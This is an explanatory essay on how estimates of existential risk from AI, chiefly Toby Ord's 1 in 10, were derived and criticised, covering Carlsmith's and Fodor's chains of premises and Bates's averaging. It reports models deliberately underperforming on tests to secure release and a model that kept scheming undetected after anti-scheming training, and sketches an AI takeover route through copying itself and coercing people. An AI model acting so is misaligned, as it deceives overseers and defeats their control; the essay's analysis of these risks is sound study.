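# The evidence behind high estimates of AI existential risk, and its critics

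## What the one-in-ten figure claims and why it matters

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the most cited estimates of this risk, a chance of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned" AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI with goals other than those people want it to have. Ord put the total risk from all causes, including engineered pandemics and asteroids, at 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of it. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he repeated the AI figure and said that none of his main estimates had changed much.

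Ord meant the number only to show the right order of magnitude (1 in 10, as against 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000), and he warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. MichaelA, who quotes these caveats in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic.

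In the same post, MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers all the existential risks from AI or only some. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control of the future. But people can also misuse an obedient system, a well-meaning system can make a disastrous mistake, and AI tools can unintentionally destabilise the balance between nuclear powers. If the figure covers only the seizure of control, Ord's estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

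### The figure's place in longtermist priorities

Longtermism is the ethical view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, because far more people may live then than now. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more demanding version, on which the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. Existential catastrophes matter so much on this view because they are permanent. Nobody can predict the effects of most other attempts to steer the distant future.

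Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out the usual argument. Its premises are that existential risk from technology, including AI, is worryingly high, that society could reduce this risk significantly, and that the future at stake is enormous. A typical low-end estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten million billion. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation.

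That last sum uses only the size of the reduction in risk, but the level of the risk limits how large that reduction can be. A risk of 1 in 10,000 can fall by at most 1 in 10,000, while a risk of 1 in 10 can fall by up to a thousand times as much. Greaves and Tarsney give a similar reason for the usual judgment that work on natural hazards such as asteroids is less cost-effective than work on dangerous technology. Ord put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, a hundredth of his figure for AI, so a donor who takes his numbers at face value has a reason to look at AI first. But the donor also needs to know how tractable each problem is and how many people already work on it.

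The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inference that if existential risk is high, reducing it should be a high priority. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% and of almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

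Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the cut is two percentage points, but the expected future it protects is short, because every later century carries the same 20% risk. If the risk is 2%, the cut is ten times smaller and the expected future is ten times longer. The two effects cancel, so the action is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, and a high estimate of risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it.

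The 1 in 10 estimate supports longtermist priorities only when combined with what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present danger. In his formula, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If risk is 20% for one century and 0.1% in each century after that, the same cut is worth about twenty centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth fewer than three. Ord thinks the danger is temporary, while Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. This forecast about later centuries gets much less attention than the 1 in 10 itself.

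Longtermists also have reasons besides Ord's estimate to focus on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, MacAskill called AI the big thing to focus on. He cited the speed of recent progress and what he considers a serious possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

The absolute level of risk matters more directly to governments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among the sharpest critics of these estimates, accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society. But they argue that a government that restricts something like the open release of AI models must be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and that a number without a visible basis is not an adequate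 justification.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

Some estimates that seem to contradict Ord's are for a different event. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview on *The Precipice*, he defined an existential catastrophe broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia that it can never leave.

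Extinction is a narrower term than existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. It defined a "catastrophe", without the word "existential", as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

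A disaster can kill a large share of the world's people and leave humanity's potential intact. Ord's example is the Black Death, which may have killed one in ten people worldwide over its whole course but did not bring down civilisation even in Europe, where the toll was far higher. An existential catastrophe also need not involve mass killing. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live very badly. Even human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe, since both Greaves and Ord allow that worthy successors, perhaps digital ones, might replace humanity with no great loss of value.

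Writers often switch between these events. A data scientist's essay on Ord's total is titled *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, though Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe. Thorstad lists Ord's 1 in 6 next to the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for a collapse of civilisation and a conference's median of 19% for extinction.

To see how much this can matter, suppose AI systems come to run the economy, the armies and the governments, and people can never take control back. The population stays in the billions and most people are reasonably comfortable. Ord's definition plausibly includes this outcome, because humanity has lost the power to choose its future, but neither of the tournament's definitions does. A forecaster might hold the following views about the next hundred years (the numbers are invented).

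| What AI does | Chance | Existential catastrophe? | Extinction? | Over 10% dead within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes permanent control; people live on | 7% | Yes | No | No |
| Takes permanent control after killing a large share of humanity | 2% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kills everyone within a few years | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causes a disaster that kills a large share; civilisation recovers | 2% | No | No | Yes |
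| **Total for each question** | | **10%** | **1%** | **5%** |

This person could honestly answer 10%, 5% or 1% when asked for "the risk from AI". The tournament's superforecasters were answering a different question from Ord's when they gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Hadshar cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because Ord's outcome is broader and his period runs twenty years longer. How much of the gap these differences explain depends on how likely one thinks the first row of the table is, and people differ widely about that.

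The broad definition makes forecasts harder to check because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Whether humans have gone extinct is a clear test, but as Greaves observes, someone who had just lived through a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. People could therefore still disagree about whether a forecast of permanent disempowerment had come true.

### What a forecast of this kind is

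Ord's 1 in 10 is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. Anyone can check the chance of rolling a three with a fair die by rolling it many times. A weather forecaster's "1 in 6 chance of rain" tomorrow concerns a single day, but one can collect all the days that got this forecast and see whether it rained on about a sixth of them. Ord's figure can't be checked in either way, because there can be no such collection of cases for an existential catastrophe.

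Forecasters of one-off events usually look for a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate. A car insurer, for instance, estimates a new driver's risk from the accident records of drivers in the same city, and may narrow the set by age or type of car. For AI, people cannot agree which past events, if any, are similar enough.

Forecasts can be scored when the events they concern repeat, or at least resolve. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. Organisers score these forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which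 counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes rain is 70% likely and forecasts 70%. The score, where lower is better, is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting either 90% or 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the honest estimate, provided that somebody eventually learns whether it rained.

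A good score depends on two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that are more likely. In a town where it rains one day in six, a forecaster who says "1 in 6" every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster might reliably pick out the wetter days but give them all probabilities twice as high as they should be.

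*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* applies this distinction to Ord. We have no observations to test his values against, so we have no basis for thinking they are well calibrated, but we can still read them as a ranking. The superforecasters in Hadshar's account lend the ranking some support, because they gave much lower probabilities than Ord but also put extinction from AI above extinction from nuclear war, and nuclear war above natural hazards. Both they and the specialists gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid such risks. A ranking is enough for that decision, but a government weighing the risk against the benefits of the technology needs more, because the answer may be different at 10% and at 0.1%.

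### Three questions for the critics

Critics tend to combine several complaints, and Narayanan and Kapoor make all of them in one essay. The complaints are easier to assess separately because each needs a different kind of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor see two ways to ground a probability so that a sceptic has to take it seriously: past frequencies, or a reliable model of how the event would come about. Estimates of asteroid risk can draw on some of each, but they argue that estimates of AI risk have neither and so rest on the forecaster's personal judgment, which amounts to a guess. This is hard to dispute as a description of where most of these numbers come from. It does not necessarily discredit them, since superforecasters also rely heavily on judgment and have done well on questions about politics. The open question is whether forecasters have enough information to make sound judgments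 about a technology that does not yet exist.

The pool of judges may be too narrow. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to join the small community that works on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting as a pastime overlaps heavily with effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's resources, in which worry about existential risk is common. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. If argument does not bring estimates closer together, the median of any group depends heavily on who was invited.

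Critics often don't address whether either defect makes the number too high or only uncertain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people fear. Replacing judgment with this data would therefore lower the estimate without improving it.

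A 10% estimate can already account for the possibility that the true risk is far lower. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the danger is serious, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it is, and a three-in-four chance that it is negligible, will also say 10%. So although the true risk could be thousands of times smaller than 10% and at most ten times larger, that doesn't by itself show that the figure is too high. A critic has to show that the errors lean in one direction, for instance because worried people are more likely to become forecasters, or because scoring rules penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for both. If they are right, the estimate should come down, and some of the priorities based on it should be lowered too. If the errors could as easily run the other way, the right correction is a wider range around the same figure.

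## How Toby Ord reached one in ten

Ord's 1 in 10 comes from Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*, which lists his best estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
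| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Without AI, it would be about 9%.

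Ord tells readers not to take the numbers as completely objective. He explained them most fully in an interview with 80,000 Hours the week the book came out, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He distinguished figures that scientists can defend, such as the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, from his own subjective estimates, which he had confined to this table. He did not expect his discussion of each danger to compel readers to accept his number. But he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and describe them only as "serious", which could mean one chance in a million or far more.

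The evidence is best for natural hazards, because humans have lived with them for about 2,000 centuries. If those hazards had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord takes the record to show that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Industrial technology has existed for only a couple of centuries, so the same reasoning rules out very little about its risks, and there is no record for AI more capable than people. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether AI ranks highest partly because it is so unprecedented. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected, since a long record lets people confirm that a risk is low.

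### The two steps

Ord splits the AI estimate into two questions. How likely is it that people build AI more capable than themselves within the next hundred years? And if they do, how likely is it that humanity loses its potential as a result? His answers are about 1 in 2 and 1 in 5, and he multiplies them:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord's estimate in the book concerns AI agents that can outperform humans in almost every task. He bases the one-in-two chance of their arrival, very roughly, on the overall view of the expert community. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public also produce a figure of about 50%, and that it fits his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science). Because these views agree, he thought anyone with a wildly different number had the burden of proof.

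This is the better supported of the two estimates, but the support consists of other people's opinions. Knowing a great deal about what current systems can do doesn't make AI researchers good at predicting what will exist in sixty years. The public's agreement adds little, because most people have no independent way to judge.

Ord began his case for the one-in-five chance of catastrophe by comparing humans with other species. Humans, rather than orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because they are more intelligent and better able to communicate, learn and work together. AI systems that surpass people in these abilities could take that control away. Humanity would then keep a future it values only if the systems shared its values or remained under its control. Ord observed that the researchers trying to ensure this find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He found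 it hard to see how anyone could put the chance of getting through safely much above 80%.

Ord also had to explain how software could gain power over the physical world. He answers that it could work through people, as Hitler and Stalin did when each rose from being one man to commanding a large share of the world's military power. An AI system might copy itself onto millions of poorly secured computers, then pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. To illustrate that such a route exists, Ord sketches one in which the system builds a vast criminal underworld and eventually has the power of a nation state. He thinks the system might well keep people around, but that this would still be a catastrophe because they would no longer decide their own future.

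Koehler objected that people would be less likely to finish building such a system, or to switch it on, as the danger became more obvious. Ord thought this deterrent was weaker than one might hope. Governments built nuclear arsenals knowing what the weapons could do, and some strategists counted mutual destruction as an advantage. He also expected the arguments about AI to remain uncertain. Some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who thought it was small would be the ones to go ahead.

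These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but none of them yields 20%. Ord said that, before looking for further evidence, he would put the chance of humans losing control between 5% and 95%, and saw no reason to start near zero. Multiplying that range by one in two gives 2.5% to 47.5%. The comparison with other species shows that control can pass to a more capable kind of agent, but not how often this happens when the less capable side designs the other. The pessimism of alignment researchers is relevant, but they are a self-selected group. Ord also said he would worry much less about an AI system that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into an agent.

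Ord thinks a rational person estimating the risk should try to be realistic. Some scientists would start with a tiny probability and demand proof before raising it, which he considers a convention of scientific debate. On his Bayesian view, people start with different impressions and revise them as evidence comes in. Enough evidence would bring them to the same probability, but there is so little about AI that they can reason well and still disagree. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, broke the problem into a longer chain of steps and arrived at a much lower figure.

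In the book, Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those he made for major risks. He also gave AI the highest number, but his 1 in 10 is an average over a broad range of possible values, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that a small amount of new evidence could move it further than his other estimates. In Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), a podcast transcript, the host read him the line about speculation, and he replied that the case was "certainly less speculative now". His main reason was that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. This shows that concern has spread to people who know the technology well, but it is evidence about opinion, and Ord added that some bright people in the field still think the danger is overblown.

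### Objections to the number and its label

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA, accepts that years of study might justify more confidence in such estimates than he has himself. Asteroid estimates can also draw on measurements and fairly well-established models. But he suspects that for many other existential risks, even the order of magnitude remains uncertain after years of study.

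A commenter on the post defended Ord's factor of three as a matter of rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the point halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 32, because the square root of ten is about 3.2. Anyone who rounds correctly to the nearest power of ten is therefore off by at most a factor of about three. This might explain Ord's factor, but it doesn't answer Aird, because it holds only if Ord has the right power of ten. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% would not be an unreasonable estimate for AI, which is lower than his caveat allows.

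Aird's other complaint, about what "unaligned AI" covers, is harder to settle from the book. Besides a system that seizes control, Ord mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He says experts disagree about which threat is the greatest. Aird considers whether Ord left some of these out because he thought them negligible, but the table has a row for a danger of one in a billion, so Ord would presumably have listed them.

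The two-step calculation narrows the estimate a little by counting only catastrophes that follow the arrival of AI more capable than people, which leaves out any that weaker systems might cause. Other cases could belong in more than one row. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus, the result would also be an engineered pandemic, and if a dictator used one to take permanent control of the world, the result might also count as a lasting dystopia. In the 2025 Metacast interview, Ord described four scenarios: takeover by an AI system, a seizure of power by people who control one, extinction through weapons developed with AI advice, and a gradual loss of wealth and influence to AI systems that outcompete people. He said he did not know which posed the most risk. Comparing another estimate with his 1 in 10 therefore depends on knowing which of these scenarios the other estimate includes.

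Four readers spent seven weeks on a critique of chapter 6, which they posted on a forum for effective altruists. They question whether Ord's judgment deserves this much weight. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that specialists make the same reasoning errors as other people, and Philip Tetlock, who found that experts on politics and economics often predict worse than simple rules do. Tetlock also found some experts who forecast very well, but the critics see no sign that Ord relied on such people or has a forecasting record of his own. They add that nobody has shown forecasts to be useful more than about five years ahead. These are good reasons not to be too confident in the 1 in 10, but they apply equally to a confident estimate of 1 in 1,000. The critics could not agree among themselves whether an unreliable number is better than none.

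The critics also object to how the chapter uses these numbers to set priorities. Ord argues that if a set of risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their size. On his figures, AI would get three times as much as engineered pandemics. The critics think people already know enough to say that the two differ in tractability. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, while nobody knows how to align very advanced AI. Suppose a given budget would remove 3% of the risk from engineered pandemics but only 1% of the risk from AI. Spending it on either would lower the total risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so the larger risk from AI would be no reason to favour it.

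### The response built into the estimate

Ord's figures assume that humanity responds to the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world mostly kept ignoring these risks, he would put the total for the century at about 1 in 3. He expects clearer signs of danger and some near misses to prompt people to act, and thinks their efforts will roughly halve the risk, to 1 in 6.

Ord chose to publish the lower number because it is his best guess at what will happen, which is what people normally mean by a probability. "Business as usual" is also hard to define, since it could mean that efforts to reduce the risk stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present rate. But he suggested that 1 in 3 might make a better headline, since humanity could remove most of that risk if it really tried.

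Ord gave no separate figure for the risk from AI if humanity does not respond to it. If the response halves that risk too, the figure would be about 1 in 5. A forecaster who says 1 in 5 for a world that ignores the problem may therefore agree with Ord, while one who says 1 in 10 for that world is more optimistic than he is. A low estimate may also assume that safety work succeeds, so it does not necessarily mean the work is unnecessary.

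Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. His estimate would therefore count a disaster in which humanity lost its last chance to keep control of its future within the hundred years, even if any deaths came later. A forecast of deaths by a certain year could leave that disaster out.

### What he has said since 2020

Ord has not replaced the 1 in 10, although several of the facts behind it have changed. In a February 2024 talk, he called the picture for AI mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games such as Go, and he worried about a far more capable agent pursuing its goal against human opposition. That scenario no longer applied directly to language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text and are not inherently agents. They had also been trained on a great deal of text about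 what people value, although getting them to act on those values remained a problem. He thought that learning from human text might make their abilities level off near the human range.

However, training such models had become so expensive that AI labs depended on large companies that wanted products quickly. Microsoft and Google had begun to race each other, which Ord feared would make it harder for the labs to stop if a system looked too dangerous. He saw governments' sudden interest in 2023 as good news. But his estimate already allowed for a response, so this interest should lower it only if governments acted sooner or more forcefully than he had expected.

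In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had gone up or down, and he said, "I'm not sure." He thought the world had been lucky that the easiest way to build capable AI turned out to involve imitating people, and he stressed that nobody had chosen this route for its safety. He was very concerned about the AI race and about signs that companies would cut corners to win it.

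By the Metacast interview that November, part of the good luck had ended. Developers had added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as programming and mathematics. Ord said this was pushing models past the human level on some of those tasks and making them behave like agents again. Models often wrote about how their work would be assessed as they reasoned, and some deliberately did badly on a test because a high score might have prevented their release. He also described an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to stop scheming, which means deceiving people in pursuit of a different goal. Afterwards a detector found no scheming, but the model was still doing it. Ord was glad that researchers could at least read much of a model's reasoning in plain English, which he would not have expected in 2020. He thought AI posed the greatest risk, especially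 in this decade, but did not give a new estimate.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview recorded in July 2026. Ord thinks AI systems that help to design their successors probably won't cause an explosive rise in capability, and that a gradual process is somewhat safer because people can notice and correct mistakes. But faster progress could still outpace safety work, and a misaligned model could pass its aims on to the next one. Ord also said that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He used the 1% to illustrate the stakes, not as a revised estimate, and the summary gives no new figure for the risk of existential catastrophe.

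Ord's dates for "transformative" AI affect the one-in-two step. He defines such AI as able to take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. His median arrival date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between about three years and more than a hundred years from now. The chance that it arrives within a century is therefore well above one in two, and could be almost 90%. If it is 80%, the old one-in-five chance of catastrophe gives a risk of 16%. To keep the risk at 10%, the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists would have to fall to about one in eight. But Ord said in 2024 that he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, and both 10% and 16% round to 1 in 10.

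## Estimates calculated from a chain of steps or from past events

Ord multiplied two probabilities to get his 1 in 10. Other writers have divided the path to catastrophe into more steps, hoping that each would be easier to judge than the whole. The probability that all the steps happen is found by multiplying together the probability of each step, assuming that any earlier steps have happened. Someone who doubts that companies will ever release a dangerous AI system should therefore count that doubt only at that step, and answer the next question as though companies had released one.

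### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks. He asks how likely it is that people will permanently lose control of the world to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do.

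| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
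| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the paper. His 40% for the third premise reflects the risk that developers could miss an unwanted drive for power, because they select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. It is no higher because he expects ordinary testing to catch many such problems, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they distrust. On the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, though a world that had allowed that much damage might not recover.

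When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He regards the product as a lower bound because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. Someone might build such a system out of curiosity, for instance, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

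In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Modest increases could account for the change, since raising the first five probabilities to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would double the total.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers of a draft gave their own probabilities in reviews that Open Philanthropy published. Their totals had a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, gave more than 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, gave 65%. At the low end, Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million.

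Nearly all of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad put the third at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put both at 40%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, Thorstad's total would have been 0.7%.

His doubts centre on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. If he is right, that is a reason to put the probability of the third premise below 40%, but a weaker reason to put it as low as 0.1%, since a claim can be true even when nobody has argued for it well.

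The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. In May 2023 their combined answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%), which cover whether people would build such systems and find them hard to align. Their answers were much lower on the last three (25%, 5% and 40%), which cover what would happen next. They gave the whole argument a 1% probability.

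### Fodor's four steps

James Fodor set out his chain of steps in a 2020 essay on *The Precipice*. Like Ord, he gives a 50% chance that within a century people will build AI able to outperform humans in essentially all activities. He then gives a 10% chance to each of three steps: that the system gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that it either kills everyone or keeps control permanently.

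0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

That is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate and about 100 times lower than Carlsmith's. (Fodor's disagreement with Ord over engineered pandemics is far larger, at more than ten-thousandfold.)

The steps in the two longer chains correspond only roughly, but closely enough to show where the estimates differ. Carlsmith's second, third and fourth premises multiply to 21% and roughly match Fodor's 10% for a reason to take over. Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises multiply to 38%, while Fodor's closest equivalents, gaining power and keeping it, multiply to 1%. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore comes from the estimates of what happens after an AI system starts trying to take control.

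Fodor doubts that intelligence is what wins power. He argues that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, but took over existing institutions and inspired loyalty and fear, which he thinks software without a body would struggle to do. He also thinks an AI system's goals might change after a takeover, as people's do, so a bad outcome might not last. An AI safety researcher who replied to him saw no reason why a system could not build relationships through a screen, as most people were doing during the pandemic. The researcher also gave a less than 1% chance that a system hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. The reply is persuasive on both points. If it is right about the second, the probability of Fodor's last step should be close to 100%, which alone would raise his total to about 0.5%.

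The three 10% figures are also rough. Fodor judged each step "unlikely" and used 10% to represent that. If he had used 20% for each step, his answer would have been eight times higher. He warned readers not to take the results very seriously.

### Objections to multiplying many steps

The researcher who replied to Fodor also put probabilities on Fodor's four steps and got about 1%, mainly because the second step received only a 5% chance. The researcher expected many AI systems to exist side by side and thought it unlikely that any single one could dominate. The researcher then merged the second and third steps into one, in which a large share of the world's AI systems want power and coordinate to take it, and got about 8%. The researcher's beliefs were the same in both estimates, but Fodor's wording had left out the scenario the researcher found most plausible.

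The number of steps also affects the estimate. A person with no idea about any of the questions might answer 50% each time, which gives 25% for two steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith worried about this effect, since people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the total. They may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, then testing and regulation have failed, and the fifth premise should look more likely than it does today.

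As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, and he was one of two reviewers who raised worries about long chains. The superforecasters' combined answers multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the total they gave. Part of that gap may come from combining many people's answers separately at each step. When Good Judgment asked them directly about existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, they said 6%. The later date and the assumption that AGI arrives both raise that answer, so it doesn't show by itself that using a chain of steps distorted their estimate.

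A deeper objection is that multiplying probabilities suits cases where disaster requires every step to go wrong. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If humanity survives only when five safeguards all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the previous ones have, the chance of survival is 33%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the paper and gave an estimate of 30%, similarly argued that asking whether a particular system will disempower humanity makes disaster seem avoidable, whereas safety requires that no developer, careful or careless, ever deploys such a system.

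Neither framing is neutral, and Carlsmith notes that a short argument can hide how many assumptions it depends on. The chain is a reasonable way to estimate the probability of one specific scenario, but it will usually underestimate the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI because it leaves out the other scenarios.

### Bates and the problem of averages

Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in a 2022 contest entry that forecasters go wrong by using a single number for each step when they are very unsure of it. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's but leaving out whether anyone will build AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7% if AGI is built.

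Bates then applied a method that Ord had developed with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler for estimating how likely it is that humans are alone in the universe. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the chosen answers together. Repeating this 5,000 times gives a spread of possible risks that leans heavily towards low values, because one low answer makes the product small and a high answer can't offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the result at 1.3%.

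For a smaller example of how the averages differ, suppose there are three steps, and at each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%.

| Answers drawn | How often | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three low | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| Two low, one high | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| One low, two high | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Three high | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The arithmetic mean of the eight results is 12.5%, and the median is 4.5%. The geometric mean is the eighth root of the results multiplied together, so a fall in one result from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by the same factor as a fall from 10% to 1%. Bates applied it to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converted the answer back into a probability, which here gives 3.2%.

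In Bates's simulation, the arithmetic mean was 9.65%, the median was a little under 3%, and the geometric mean was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The headline figure of 1.6% does not follow from the simulation. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk was above 35%. If the runs represent the chances of living in different kinds of world, those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk. The arithmetic mean is the right average for someone betting on the outcome. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling several experts' opinions about the same question. Bates defended it on roughly those grounds but conceded that the choice was debatable.

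A few very low answers also have a large effect on the geometric mean. When Bates, at a reader's suggestion, removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Only ten of the 42 people had given any answer below 10%.

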